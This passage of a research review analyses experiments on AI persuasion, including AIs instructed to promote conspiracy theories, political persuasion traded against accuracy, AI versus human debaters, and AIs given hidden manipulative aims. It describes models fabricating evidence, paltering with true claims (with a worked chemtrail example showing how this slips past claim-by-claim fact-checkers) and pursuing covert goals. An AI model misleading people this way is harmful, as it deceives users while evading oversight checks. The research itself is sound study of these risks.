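The bunking AI took the same side in Studies 2 and 3, but its average accuracy rose by 18 points, so comparing the two studies helps show how accuracy affected its ratings. Its lead in the ratings shrank, as one would expect if invented evidence had made it seem more impressive. If participants had been penalising it for false claims, removing most of those claims should have increased its lead. The lead may also have shrunk because some of the AIs assigned to bunking did not argue for the theory. If the ratings cover everyone assigned to bunking, about one in seven came from people who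 had talked to such an AI, and they may have rated it much as they would have rated a debunker. Comparing ratings across the studies using only conversations in which the AI did as instructed would separate the two explanations.

The remaining advantage also matters for the question about agreement and novelty. The AI in Study 3 had little invented evidence to offer, yet it still seemed a bit more informative than the debunking AI. Perhaps the true facts that conspiracy theorists cite are less widely known than the official account.

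### Misleading with true claims

The bunking AI in Study 3 made almost as few false claims as the debunking AI, and it still moved people towards theories that were nearly always false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, a term from research on negotiation. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguished it from a lie of commission, in which the speaker says something false, and a lie of omission, in which the speaker passively leaves out something relevant. A seller who keeps quiet about a car's faulty engine lies by omission. If the buyer asks about the engine, the seller palters by replying, truthfully, that the car started first time on the coldest day of the winter.

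Suppose an AI wants to convince someone of the chemtrail theory without saying anything false. It could make three claims:

1. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Army sprayed zinc cadmium sulfide over American cities as part of secret tests.
2. Aircraft today release silver iodide into clouds to make rain.
3. Scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

All three facts are true, but given together in reply to someone who asked about white trails in the sky, they suggest that the government has a long-running programme of spraying people from the air. The AI can give this impression without stating it, by leaving out that the trails are condensation and that the three facts are unrelated to them.

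An automated fact-check of the kind used in these studies would rate the AI as almost entirely accurate. The checker receives each claim on its own, without the order of the claims, the question they answered or the impression they left. It also doesn't receive hedges and commentary, where an AI might include a remark such as "it makes you wonder what else they haven't told us". This remark contains no claim to check, but it causes much of the misleading effect.

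The AI seems to have persuaded people with accurate claims even when it was free to lie. In Study 2, the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest average accuracy raised belief by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the 11.9 points overall. In Study 1, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 10.7 points, against 13.6 overall. Accuracy was not randomised, and the theories that an AI can defend with accurate claims may also be more plausible, but the comparison does show that large effects didn't require many false claims.

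Paltering also makes the comparison between ratings and accuracy depend on how accuracy is measured. The two AIs in Study 3 differed by only 4 points in the accuracy of their individual claims, so similar ratings would seem about right. But one AI still argued for false theories and the other against them, so the truth of their conclusions differed as much as in the other studies. Judged by those conclusions, participants again gave slightly better ratings to the AI that misled them.

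An automatic check for this would have to look at whole messages and at what they leave out. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instructs a language-model judge to look for statements that are technically true but intentionally omit key context. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on misleading news, describes a method that compares an article with its wider context and writes out the missing fact in plain words for a later step to use. Either approach could be applied to persuasive conversations, but both are harder than checking a claim, because any short message leaves out most of the facts about its subject and the judge has to decide which of them would have changed the reader's mind.

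A participant is in a worse position than the judge. A participant who looked up the three chemtrail claims during the conversation would find them all correct, and might reasonably trust the AI more.

### Newer models

In Study 4, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four then-current models, and again to either bunking or debunking. The models had their standard safeguards, as in Study 2.

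| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when bunking | Change in belief, bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the four models promoted conspiracy theories more effectively than GPT-4o had. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory when told to argue for it, and belief fell. Among the other three, the model with the smallest share of false claims had the largest effect, so making more false claims wasn't what made one of these models more persuasive than another. But this isn't evidence that lying backfires, because the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

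Costello and colleagues pooled conversations from all four studies, keeping only those in which the AI had argued as instructed. They combined ratings of argument strength, new information, collaboration and impartiality into one score and found a gap of 0.23 standard deviations between the two conditions. Debunking has the higher ratings in the sentence that reports this result, but the word "debunking" there is very probably a slip for "bunking". Bunking has the higher ratings in the paper's abstract and discussion, and in the separate results of Studies 1 and 2. To outweigh the earlier studies, participants in Study 4 would have had to prefer the debunking AI by more than a full standard deviation. The pooled gap in trust is 0.09, the same as the gap in favour of bunking in each of the first two studies.

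The pooled analysis also contains the closest thing to a test of whether ratings follow accuracy from one conversation to the next. The researchers checked whether the gap between the two conditions differed in conversations with more false claims and found no clear sign that it did (p = .12, meaning a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in about 12% of such studies). They conclude that the advantage did not vary with accuracy.

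That is weaker evidence than it may seem. If participants took half a point off an AI's rating for every false claim, whichever side the AI argued, the gap between bunking and debunking would be the same at every level of accuracy. The test would find nothing, just as it would if participants noticed no false claims at all. Telling these cases apart requires the slope within each condition, meaning how much lower the rating is, on average, when the same AI arguing the same side makes more false claims.

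On one measure in Study 4, debunking did have a larger effect than bunking. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After bunking, it rose by 8.8 points for Claude, 8.5 for Grok and about 4 for Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Yet the three models had changed private belief about as much when bunking as when debunking. The difference in sharing was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction.

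Costello and colleagues think that people may be more cautious about sharing something that could turn out to be false. If so, participants had doubts about what the bunking AI told them that their ratings of it didn't reflect. It's also possible that they had no such doubts and just didn't want to look like conspiracy theorists to their friends, in which case they would have been no more willing to share a true theory with the same reputation.

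## Political persuasion experiments that fact-checked the AI's claims

Almost all the conspiracy theories in the experiments above were false, so an AI that argued for one had little accurate evidence to use. In contrast, it is usually possible to argue for either side of a political issue, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, using only accurate claims, so an AI has less need to mislead people. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how accurate AIs were when arguing about political issues, and how their accuracy changed when they became more persuasive.

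### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 UK adults took part in at least one of three studies. Many joined more than one, so the total of 76,977 participants counts them more than once. Each participant was randomly given one of 707 policy statements, some left-leaning and some right-leaning. One statement, for example, was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

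The AI always argued for the statement. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about a harmless subject, such as cats or working from home.

The 19 models ranged from a very small open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which were thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training.

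In each conversation, the AI received one of eight prompts chosen at random. The table shows the effect of each prompt compared with the basic one, averaged over all the studies. It also shows the number of checkable claims the AI made with each prompt in Study 3, which used only the larger commercial models.

| Prompt | What the AI had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation, Study 3 |
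|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give facts and evidence, especially new ones | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 | 6.9 |
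| Moral reframing | Appeal to the participant's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen first, then argue gently | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Prompts that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, or 0.76 in the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. With only eight prompts, its confidence interval is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. An exception was the norms prompt, which produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but persuaded people no better than the basic one, so the kind of claim must matter too.

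The researchers also trained some of the AIs to be more persuasive. The method that worked best used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. They took 56,283 conversations from Study 1, cut them off at different points, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In later studies, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

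The researchers wanted the reward model to predict persuasion. To aid training, they also had it predict the four ratings that participants gave their conversations, and whether participants would give a message a "thumbs up" for being compelling. They did not explicitly train it to favor false claims, or even claims in general.

### Checking 466,769 claims

GPT-4o extracted the 466,769 checkable claims from the AIs' 668,823 messages. Another version of GPT-4o, which could search the web, then scored each claim and gave a short justification with links.

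To test the automated fact-checker, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in each of 198 messages by hand and scored their accuracy. The automated results correlated with the average of the two at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. The fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated with each other at only 0.67. The automated scores agreed more closely with the average partly because averaging two people's scores cancels out some of their individual errors.

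All 198 messages in this test came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models, so the test doesn't show how well the checker handles a less accurate model like Grok-3. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly across the range of accuracy scores. That makes a high correlation easier to get than in an ordinary sample, where most scores are closer together.

Comparisons between prompts still work if the checker is equally strict or lenient under all of them, but they are less reliable if its errors depend on the prompt. An AI asked for new information will cite more obscure statistics, which are harder to find online even when they are true. If the checker gave low scores to claims it couldn't confirm, some of the fall in accuracy described below would reflect the difficulty of checking rather than more false claims. The human fact-checkers would have had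 the same difficulty, so their agreement with the checker doesn't rule this out.

### More claims, but a smaller share of them accurate

Across all three studies, the average claim scored 77 out of 100, and 81% of claims counted as accurate. Accuracy varied widely between models and prompts. The table shows Study 3, with the seven other prompts combined. The last column shows average agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot", from 0 to 100.

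| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) | Felt they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Other | 2.9 | 89.5% | 8.5 | 65.6 |
| | Information | 10.9 | 84.4% | 10.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 8.3 | 82.0% | 10.5 | 67.4 |
| | Information | 22.3 | 72.2% | 15.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Other | 9.4 | 78.3% | 11.8 | 70.8 |
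| | Information | 27.8 | 62.1% | 15.4 | 80.3 |
| Grok-3 | Other | 13.0 | 73.2% | 9.0 | 66.0 |
| | Information | 35.3 | 44.9% | 11.8 | 74.8 |

For every model, the information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, increased the number of claims and the persuasive effect but reduced the share of claims that were accurate. That share fell by 5 percentage points for the older GPT-4o and by 28 for Grok-3, which made more inaccurate claims than accurate ones under this prompt. GPT-4.5 was less accurate in Study 2 than in Study 3. In Study 2, 56% of its claims were accurate under the information prompt and 70% under the other prompts.

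The same trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared even when the prompt didn't change. Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI's further training made GPT-4o about 3.5 points more persuasive, while its share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points. Using the reward model with two open Llama models made them 2.3 points more persuasive and added about one claim per conversation, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

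Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone used every method at once. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the combinations of AI model, prompt, training and personalisation that it predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start, the effect was 26.1 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average, and 30.0% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

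More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among open models of different sizes given the same training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from Study 1 raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same. But the methods that most increased persuasion in the best models tended to make them less accurate.

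### Did the false claims do the persuading?

This trade-off has two possible explanations. False claims may be more persuasive, perhaps because an AI can invent better evidence than it can find. Or people may be persuaded by the number of claims, and an AI that makes more of them gets more wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for the second explanation, in which inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims.

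Part of their evidence comes from an experiment within Study 2, in which they told some copies of Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. These copies made more inaccurate claims than copies given the ordinary information prompt, but persuaded people slightly less (a difference of −0.73 points, with a confidence interval from −1.74 to 0.28).

This is a weak test of how persuasive fabricated claims are, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Conversations with the information prompt in Study 2 contained about nine claims on average, so the instruction added roughly one inaccurate claim for every four participants. Even if false claims were several times as persuasive as true ones, the effect of such a small change would have been too small to detect. The result does show that asking this model to fabricate didn't make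 it more persuasive.

The other evidence comes from analyses of all the conditions in each study. The researchers used the total number of claims in an average conversation, and the number that were inaccurate, to predict how far opinions moved. If false claims had extra persuasive power, the number of inaccurate claims would be expected to have a positive coefficient, but it didn't in any of the analyses.

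In Study 3, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion. Each additional inaccurate claim was associated with almost no extra persuasion, a difference of −0.30 points (interval −0.51 to −0.08). In Study 2, the estimated difference was similar, at −0.35 points, but its interval included zero.

This could mean that participants gave less weight to false claims, in which case they were noticing something about accuracy after all. But the analysis compares conditions, not individual claims, and the conditions differ in many other ways. Grok-3 made by far the most inaccurate claims in Study 3 and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. If people disliked its style, that would wrongly appear in the analysis as an effect of its false claims. This error can be large, as in the first part of Study 1, where each inaccurate claim was associated with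 a penalty of 3.45 points. It is hard to believe that one false claim had that much effect, and more likely that the smallest models were bad at both facts and persuasion.

The by-product explanation also fits the AI's task under the information prompt. There are only so many good statistics on a policy, and the AI is least likely to get the best-known ones wrong. If it must provide 25 or more claims in a short chat and is told to prefer facts the participant hasn't heard, it will soon have to use lesser-known ones.

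By contrast, Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half. The two findings are compatible because false claims probably matter more to persuasion when the position itself is false. An AI arguing for a tax cut can replace its false claims with true ones, but there may be little true evidence to replace an invented document about chemtrails.

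### What participants felt they had learned

The supplement reports how much participants felt they had learned (the learning rating) for each model and prompt. The researchers used this rating as a measure of how much information the AI provided, to check their claim counts in case an AI's writing style had misled both the software and the fact-checkers. The results were consistent with using the rating this way.

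Every model in Study 3 was less accurate under the information prompt but got a higher learning rating. The newer GPT-4o's rating rose from 70.8 to 80.3, while its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Grok-3's rating rose from 66.0 to 74.8, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 45%. The same was true of both models tested this way in Study 2, making six comparisons in total.

For the newer GPT-4o, the standard errors and group sizes imply a ranking probability of about 62% in favour of the information prompt, close to the preference for the bunking AI in the conspiracy experiments.

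Participants who said they had learned more under the information prompt were probably right, even though they had also picked up more falsehoods. Under that prompt, GPT-4o made about 17 accurate claims per conversation, compared with about 7 under the other prompts, and about 10 inaccurate claims instead of 2. Since the prompt told the AI to focus on new information, a higher rating partly shows that the AI followed its instructions.

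The training experiments on the Llama models show more clearly that the amount of information can change separately from its accuracy. The reward model and the imitation training both increased the number of claims, but they changed accuracy in opposite directions.

| Training method | Change in claims per conversation | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) | Change in learning rating |
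|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +1.15 | −2.2 | +3.28 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.42 | +4.9 | +1.24 |

With the reward model, the rating rose by about 2.9 points for each extra claim (3.28/1.15). If participants cared only about the number of claims, imitation training, which added 0.42 claims, should have raised the rating by 0.42 × 2.9, or 1.2 points. The actual increase was 1.24. Participants therefore don't seem to have rated the AI higher for being more accurate after imitation training, or lower for being less accurate with the reward model. The calculation is rough, because both methods may also have changed the AI's manner, and the interval for the 1.24 runs from 0.51 to 1.96. But a large effect of accuracy on ratings would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

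Comparisons between the commercial models are harder to interpret because the models that made more claims were almost always less accurate. Across the eight rows of the Study 3 table, the correlation between the number of claims and the share of accurate claims is −0.96, so these comparisons can't show which of the two affected the ratings. Accuracy may have mattered a little. Under the information prompt, Grok-3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones, and its learning rating was below those of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. However, Grok-3's rating was also lower than its number of claims would suggest under the other prompts, where it was much more accurate. Participants may have liked Grok-3 less, or stopped absorbing information after about 20 claims.

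Even so, under the information prompt, participants didn't rate Grok-3 lower than the older GPT-4o, although Grok-3's share of accurate claims was 40 percentage points lower. Grok-3 scored 2.3 points higher, with an interval of about −0.9 to 5.5.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the closest to a choice that a company might face. Under the seven other prompts, participants rated the March 2025 version 5.2 points higher on learning than the August 2024 version (interval 4.2 to 6.2), but its share of accurate claims was 11 percentage points lower. The ranking probability is only about 56%, so a single rating is weak evidence of which version a person talked to. But a company that averaged 100 ratings for each version would rank the less accurate one higher about 94% of the time.

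Across the eight prompts, the learning rating also predicted persuasion well. Its correlation with participants' final opinions was 0.90 (interval 0.55 to 1.00), at least as high as the claim count's. Some of this correlation may come from the order of the questions, since participants gave the rating just after seeing how far their opinion had moved.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion often rose as accuracy fell, and participants' sense of having learned something rose along with persuasion. This doesn't show that participants trusted the less accurate AI. The researchers asked about trust in AI technologies only before the conversation, and none of the four ratings participants gave afterwards covered whether the AI was honest, fair or accurate. A participant could feel they had learned a lot and still suspect that some of it was wrong.

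The researchers could use their data to test more closely whether conversations with less accurate claims got lower ratings for argument strength. They scored the claims in each conversation, so they could compare conversations with the same model, prompt and number of claims. Participants could also give individual messages a "thumbs up", which would allow a finer comparison between messages within one conversation.

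### Voters and presidential candidates

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Rand and colleagues tested AI persuasion on voters in the US, Canada and Poland. The referees' reports that accompany the paper describe an earlier version that covered only the US. More than 2,000 people discussed the 2024 presidential election with an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and 500 discussed a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

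The conversations about the presidential candidates moved people by two or three points on a 0–100 scale. The shift was much smaller than in the UK experiments, which is unsurprising because nearly all voters already had an opinion of Trump. About a third of the effect remained after a month, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions in Study 1 of the UK experiments.

The AI that supported Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one that supported Harris. According to one referee, persuasive success was correlated with politeness and fact-based arguments but not with accuracy. This fits the by-product explanation, but the referee pointed out that the evidence was only correlational and asked for an experiment that added or removed misinformation.

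Another referee questioned what the accuracy scores covered. For example, a checker could treat an AI's statement that Trump managed the Covid pandemic effectively as a factual claim or as an opinion. This choice affects the size of the accuracy gap, because a debatable statement can lower an AI's score only if the checker treats it as a factual claim. A comparison between political sides also depends on the checker being equally strict with both, which a high overall correlation with human fact-checkers doesn't guarantee.

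This design has an advantage over the conspiracy experiments for studying ratings, because in those experiments only the less accurate AI agreed with what participants half believed. In an election, some voters already agree with each AI, so researchers can compare how Trump supporters rate the pro-Trump AI with how Harris supporters rate the pro-Harris AI. Both groups hear arguments for their own side, but one group's AI is less accurate. If the two groups gave similar ratings, it couldn't be because only the less accurate AI agreed with its audience. Researchers would still have to allow for one group rating AI more generously in general, for example by using each group's ratings of the opposing AI as a baseline.

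A third referee suggested that voters may see an AI that talks about policy as more objective than a person, and that this may be why it persuades them. If so, voters could rate an AI as objective just because it is a machine, whether or not its claims were accurate.

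## Participants' ratings of AI and expert human persuaders

If people rate an AI as more objective only because it is a machine, the effect should weaken when nobody tells them what they are talking to. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had each participant chat by text with either an AI or a human, without saying which. Many participants may have guessed from the AI's speed, since no human can type 300 words in a second. In one experiment, the researchers also slowed some of the AIs to human speed and compared the ratings.

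### AI against laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy. The AIs were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, though not every experiment used all six. All had instructions to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

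The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, laypeople selected as the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
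|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance.

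### Limiting the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. The second experiment therefore included an AI that had to keep to about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

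The models didn't obey a fixed word limit reliably, so the researchers reset the target each day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This method matched the AI's average length to the debaters', but individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

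*Gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* points out that whether the tie counts against the AI depends on what one considers a fair comparison. Real chatbots don't have the limited AI's constraint, so the unlimited AI is the better guide to how persuasive they would be. The limited AI is more useful for understanding ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions, and both argued for the same policies with the same persuasion strategy.

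### How the ratings changed

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the changes in five of the seven ratings in their text:

| Rating | Limited AI compared with unlimited AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Made strong arguments | −11.8 |
| Felt they learned a lot | −11.8 |
| Felt understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyed the conversation | −6.4 |
| Partner seemed human | +7.5 |

These changes are large for this field. If learning ratings varied between people about as much as they did for the newer GPT-4o in 2025, a fall of 11.8 points means that a random participant who met the unlimited AI would give a higher rating than one who met the limited AI about 65% of the time. The equivalent figure for the largest gap between the bunking and debunking AIs in the conspiracy experiments was 62%. Limiting how much an AI could write, and how fast, seems to have affected its ratings at least as much as switching it from debunking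 a conspiracy theory to promoting one.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the limit mainly affected the information the AI provided, not its warmth or rapport. The two informational ratings fell the most, but ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by more than half as much. The delays may partly explain this, because conversations with the limited AI lasted 6.4 turns on average, so participants spent about ten minutes waiting for replies. In 51 words, the AI also had less room to respond to everything a participant had said, which could make participants feel less understood.

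The limited AI seemed more human to participants, but they rated it lower on the other four qualities and it persuaded them less. Any benefit from seeming human was therefore too small to offset the persuasiveness the AI lost because of the limit.

### Length, speed or number of claims?

The limit changed the length of the messages, the delay before them and the number of claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Any of these changes could lower the learning rating. To separate their effects, researchers would need to test other versions of the AI, such as one that sent short replies immediately, one that sent long replies slowly, and one that sent long replies with few claims.

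Judging by the 2025 experiments, the delay may account for little of the fall in the learning rating. When the information prompt raised the newer GPT-4o from about 9 claims to 28, without changing its speed, its learning rating rose by 9.5 points. The limit reduced the number of claims by about the same factor, and the rating fell by 11.8 points. But the models and participants differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. It also doesn't separate the effect of claims from that of length, since an AI that makes three times as many claims usually writes more.

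Participants felt they learned less from the limited AI than from the unlimited AI, even though the limited AI made more checkable claims per word. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 turns of 294 words), with roughly one checkable claim every 52 words. The limited AI wrote about 330 words, with roughly one every 27 words. Participants may have been judging the total amount of information, or they may have learned less from each claim because the limited AI had no room to explain it.

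The number of claims doesn't fully explain the loss of persuasion either. The coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation. The unlimited AI made 37, or eight times as many, and was 4.1 points more persuasive. That is about 1.4 points for each doubling of claims. At that rate, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 should have reduced its persuasive effect by about 2.2 points, but the effect fell by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5).

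The same arithmetic implies that the limited AI, with 12 claims, should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2 points, but the two were level. Perhaps the long delays made the AI less persuasive, or its claims needed more explanation than it could fit in. The debaters may also have chosen their few claims better. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, because the calculation uses rounded averages and assumes that each doubling of the number of claims has the same effect. Still, the discrepancy suggests that the number of claims does not explain the whole effect of the limit.

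### Do the ratings help explain the persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues use the ratings as a clue to why the AI was persuasive. If the limit makes the AI less persuasive and mainly lowers its informational ratings, then the information it gave probably made it persuasive. They don't claim that high ratings cause persuasion.

They support this with a comparison across groups of conversations. The logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89), with similar figures for humans alone and for AIs alone. The figure for humans is less certain because the first two experiments had only four groups of human persuaders, counting the debaters twice. An R² of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of 0.94, and with four points the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to almost 1.

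They also tested whether AI still had an advantage over humans after allowing for the number of claims. Without the limited AI, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (interval −3.0 to 1.1). With it included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant, which is consistent with the number of claims explaining much of AI's advantage. But ordinary AI conversations contained far more claims than human ones, so few conversations could be compared directly at the same number of claims. The limited AI provides some of the missing comparisons, and including it moves the estimate in favour of humans, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

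The abstract states that AI's advantage "stemmed from" rapidly providing more information, while the caption to the relevant figure uses the weaker "is associated with". Because assignment was random, we can conclude that the limit reduced both persuasion and ratings. Information is a plausible reason, but the experiment didn't vary it separately from length and speed.

The ratings can't show whether good ratings themselves persuade people, because being persuaded may also raise the ratings. It would probably raise ratings of argument strength and learning more than ratings of how human the partner seemed. If the ratings partly reflected how far people had moved, we would therefore expect those two informational ratings to fall the most. Testing whether good ratings persuade people would require changing the ratings without changing the conversation, perhaps by telling some participants beforehand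 that others had found this partner's arguments strong.

The donation study, in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, offers another reason for caution about these ratings. Participants rated the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, above the professional canvassers on all seven tactics, although the researchers had told it to use only one, facts about what donations achieve. Its lead was 10.3 points on that tactic, but 15.0 on helping people make a concrete plan to give and 12.6 on building up from small commitments to larger ones. Claude may have used these other tactics without being told to, or participants may have credited it with tactics it didn't use, perhaps because it had convinced them. Independent coders could check the transcripts to find out.

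### Did participants notice inaccurate claims?

There were differences in accuracy between the persuaders for participants to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. They give the accuracy scores for each type of persuader only in a supplementary figure.

The question about lying provides a direct test, because it asks about something close to accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up". If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the less accurate of two random conversations gets the higher lying rating is

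1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.05, this gives just under 52%, barely better than tossing a coin.

Suppose a company fact-checked only the 10% of conversations with the highest lying ratings. With a correlation of 0.05, those conversations would be about 0.09 standard deviations less accurate than average. If the share of inaccurate claims had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across conversations, the company would find a share less than 2 percentage points higher than in a random sample.

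Measurement error probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. But even if only 30% of the variation in each measure were real, the correlation without this error would be about 0.17, and of any two conversations, the one rated higher for lying would be the less accurate about 55% of the time.

Combining different persuaders could also hide part of any link between this rating and accuracy, for instance if participants suspected fast, fluent AIs of making things up regardless of their accuracy. Still, the rating hardly tracked accuracy, though it had the best chance of doing so of any covered so far.

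Participants' opinions don't suggest that they discounted false claims either. The total number of claims predicted persuasive effects better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). If people had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But with so few groups, one unusual model could produce this difference, and in the largest-model experiment of 2025, inaccurate claims seemed to add almost nothing to persuasion.

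AI's lead over humans was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). The more knowledgeable participants may have been better at spotting false claims, but they would also have found fewer of the AI's facts new, which could explain the smaller lead instead.

The psychologist Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, is more hopeful about the earlier political experiments. He considers it good news that AIs persuade people with evidence and arguments instead of psychological tricks, and he expects that if models sacrifice accuracy, people will learn to distrust them and they will become less persuasive. The correlation of 0.05 suggests that people would learn little of this distrust from the conversations themselves. They could still learn it from journalists, fact-checkers or later experience, which Stafford also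 counts on, but the participants in these experiments rated their partner immediately after the chat, before any of those could correct them. People might also come to distrust AI in general, including the accurate models.

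## AI told to manipulate or given a hidden aim

In the experiments described so far, the AI misled people mainly through false or selective claims. Three research groups have tested other kinds of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or a sales pitch presented as neutral advice, by giving an AI an aim it had to hide from participants. They also told some of the AIs to use manipulative tactics. The main results of these studies don't include claim accuracy, so they address the related question of whether people give lower ratings to an AI that manipulates them.

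### Nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, one for each combination of country (the UK, the US or India) and domain (policy, finance or health). In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a slower sleeping tablet with few side effects and one that works within 20 minutes but often causes grogginess the next morning. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, so participants had no outside knowledge of them.

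Each study randomly assigned about a third of its participants to each of three conditions:

- The cue-instructed AI had a covert goal, such as moving the participant towards the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- The goal-only AI had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to use cues. Its instructions also ruled out inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.
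- The control group met no AI and turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side.

Participants gave their view on a 0–100 scale before and after the AI tried to persuade them. The researchers counted two groups instead of averaging the changes: people who crossed to the persuader's side of the midpoint ("flipped"), and people already on that side who moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale ("strengthened"). For example, someone who opposed a policy at 40 and faced an AI that argued against it had to end at 20 or below to count as strengthened.

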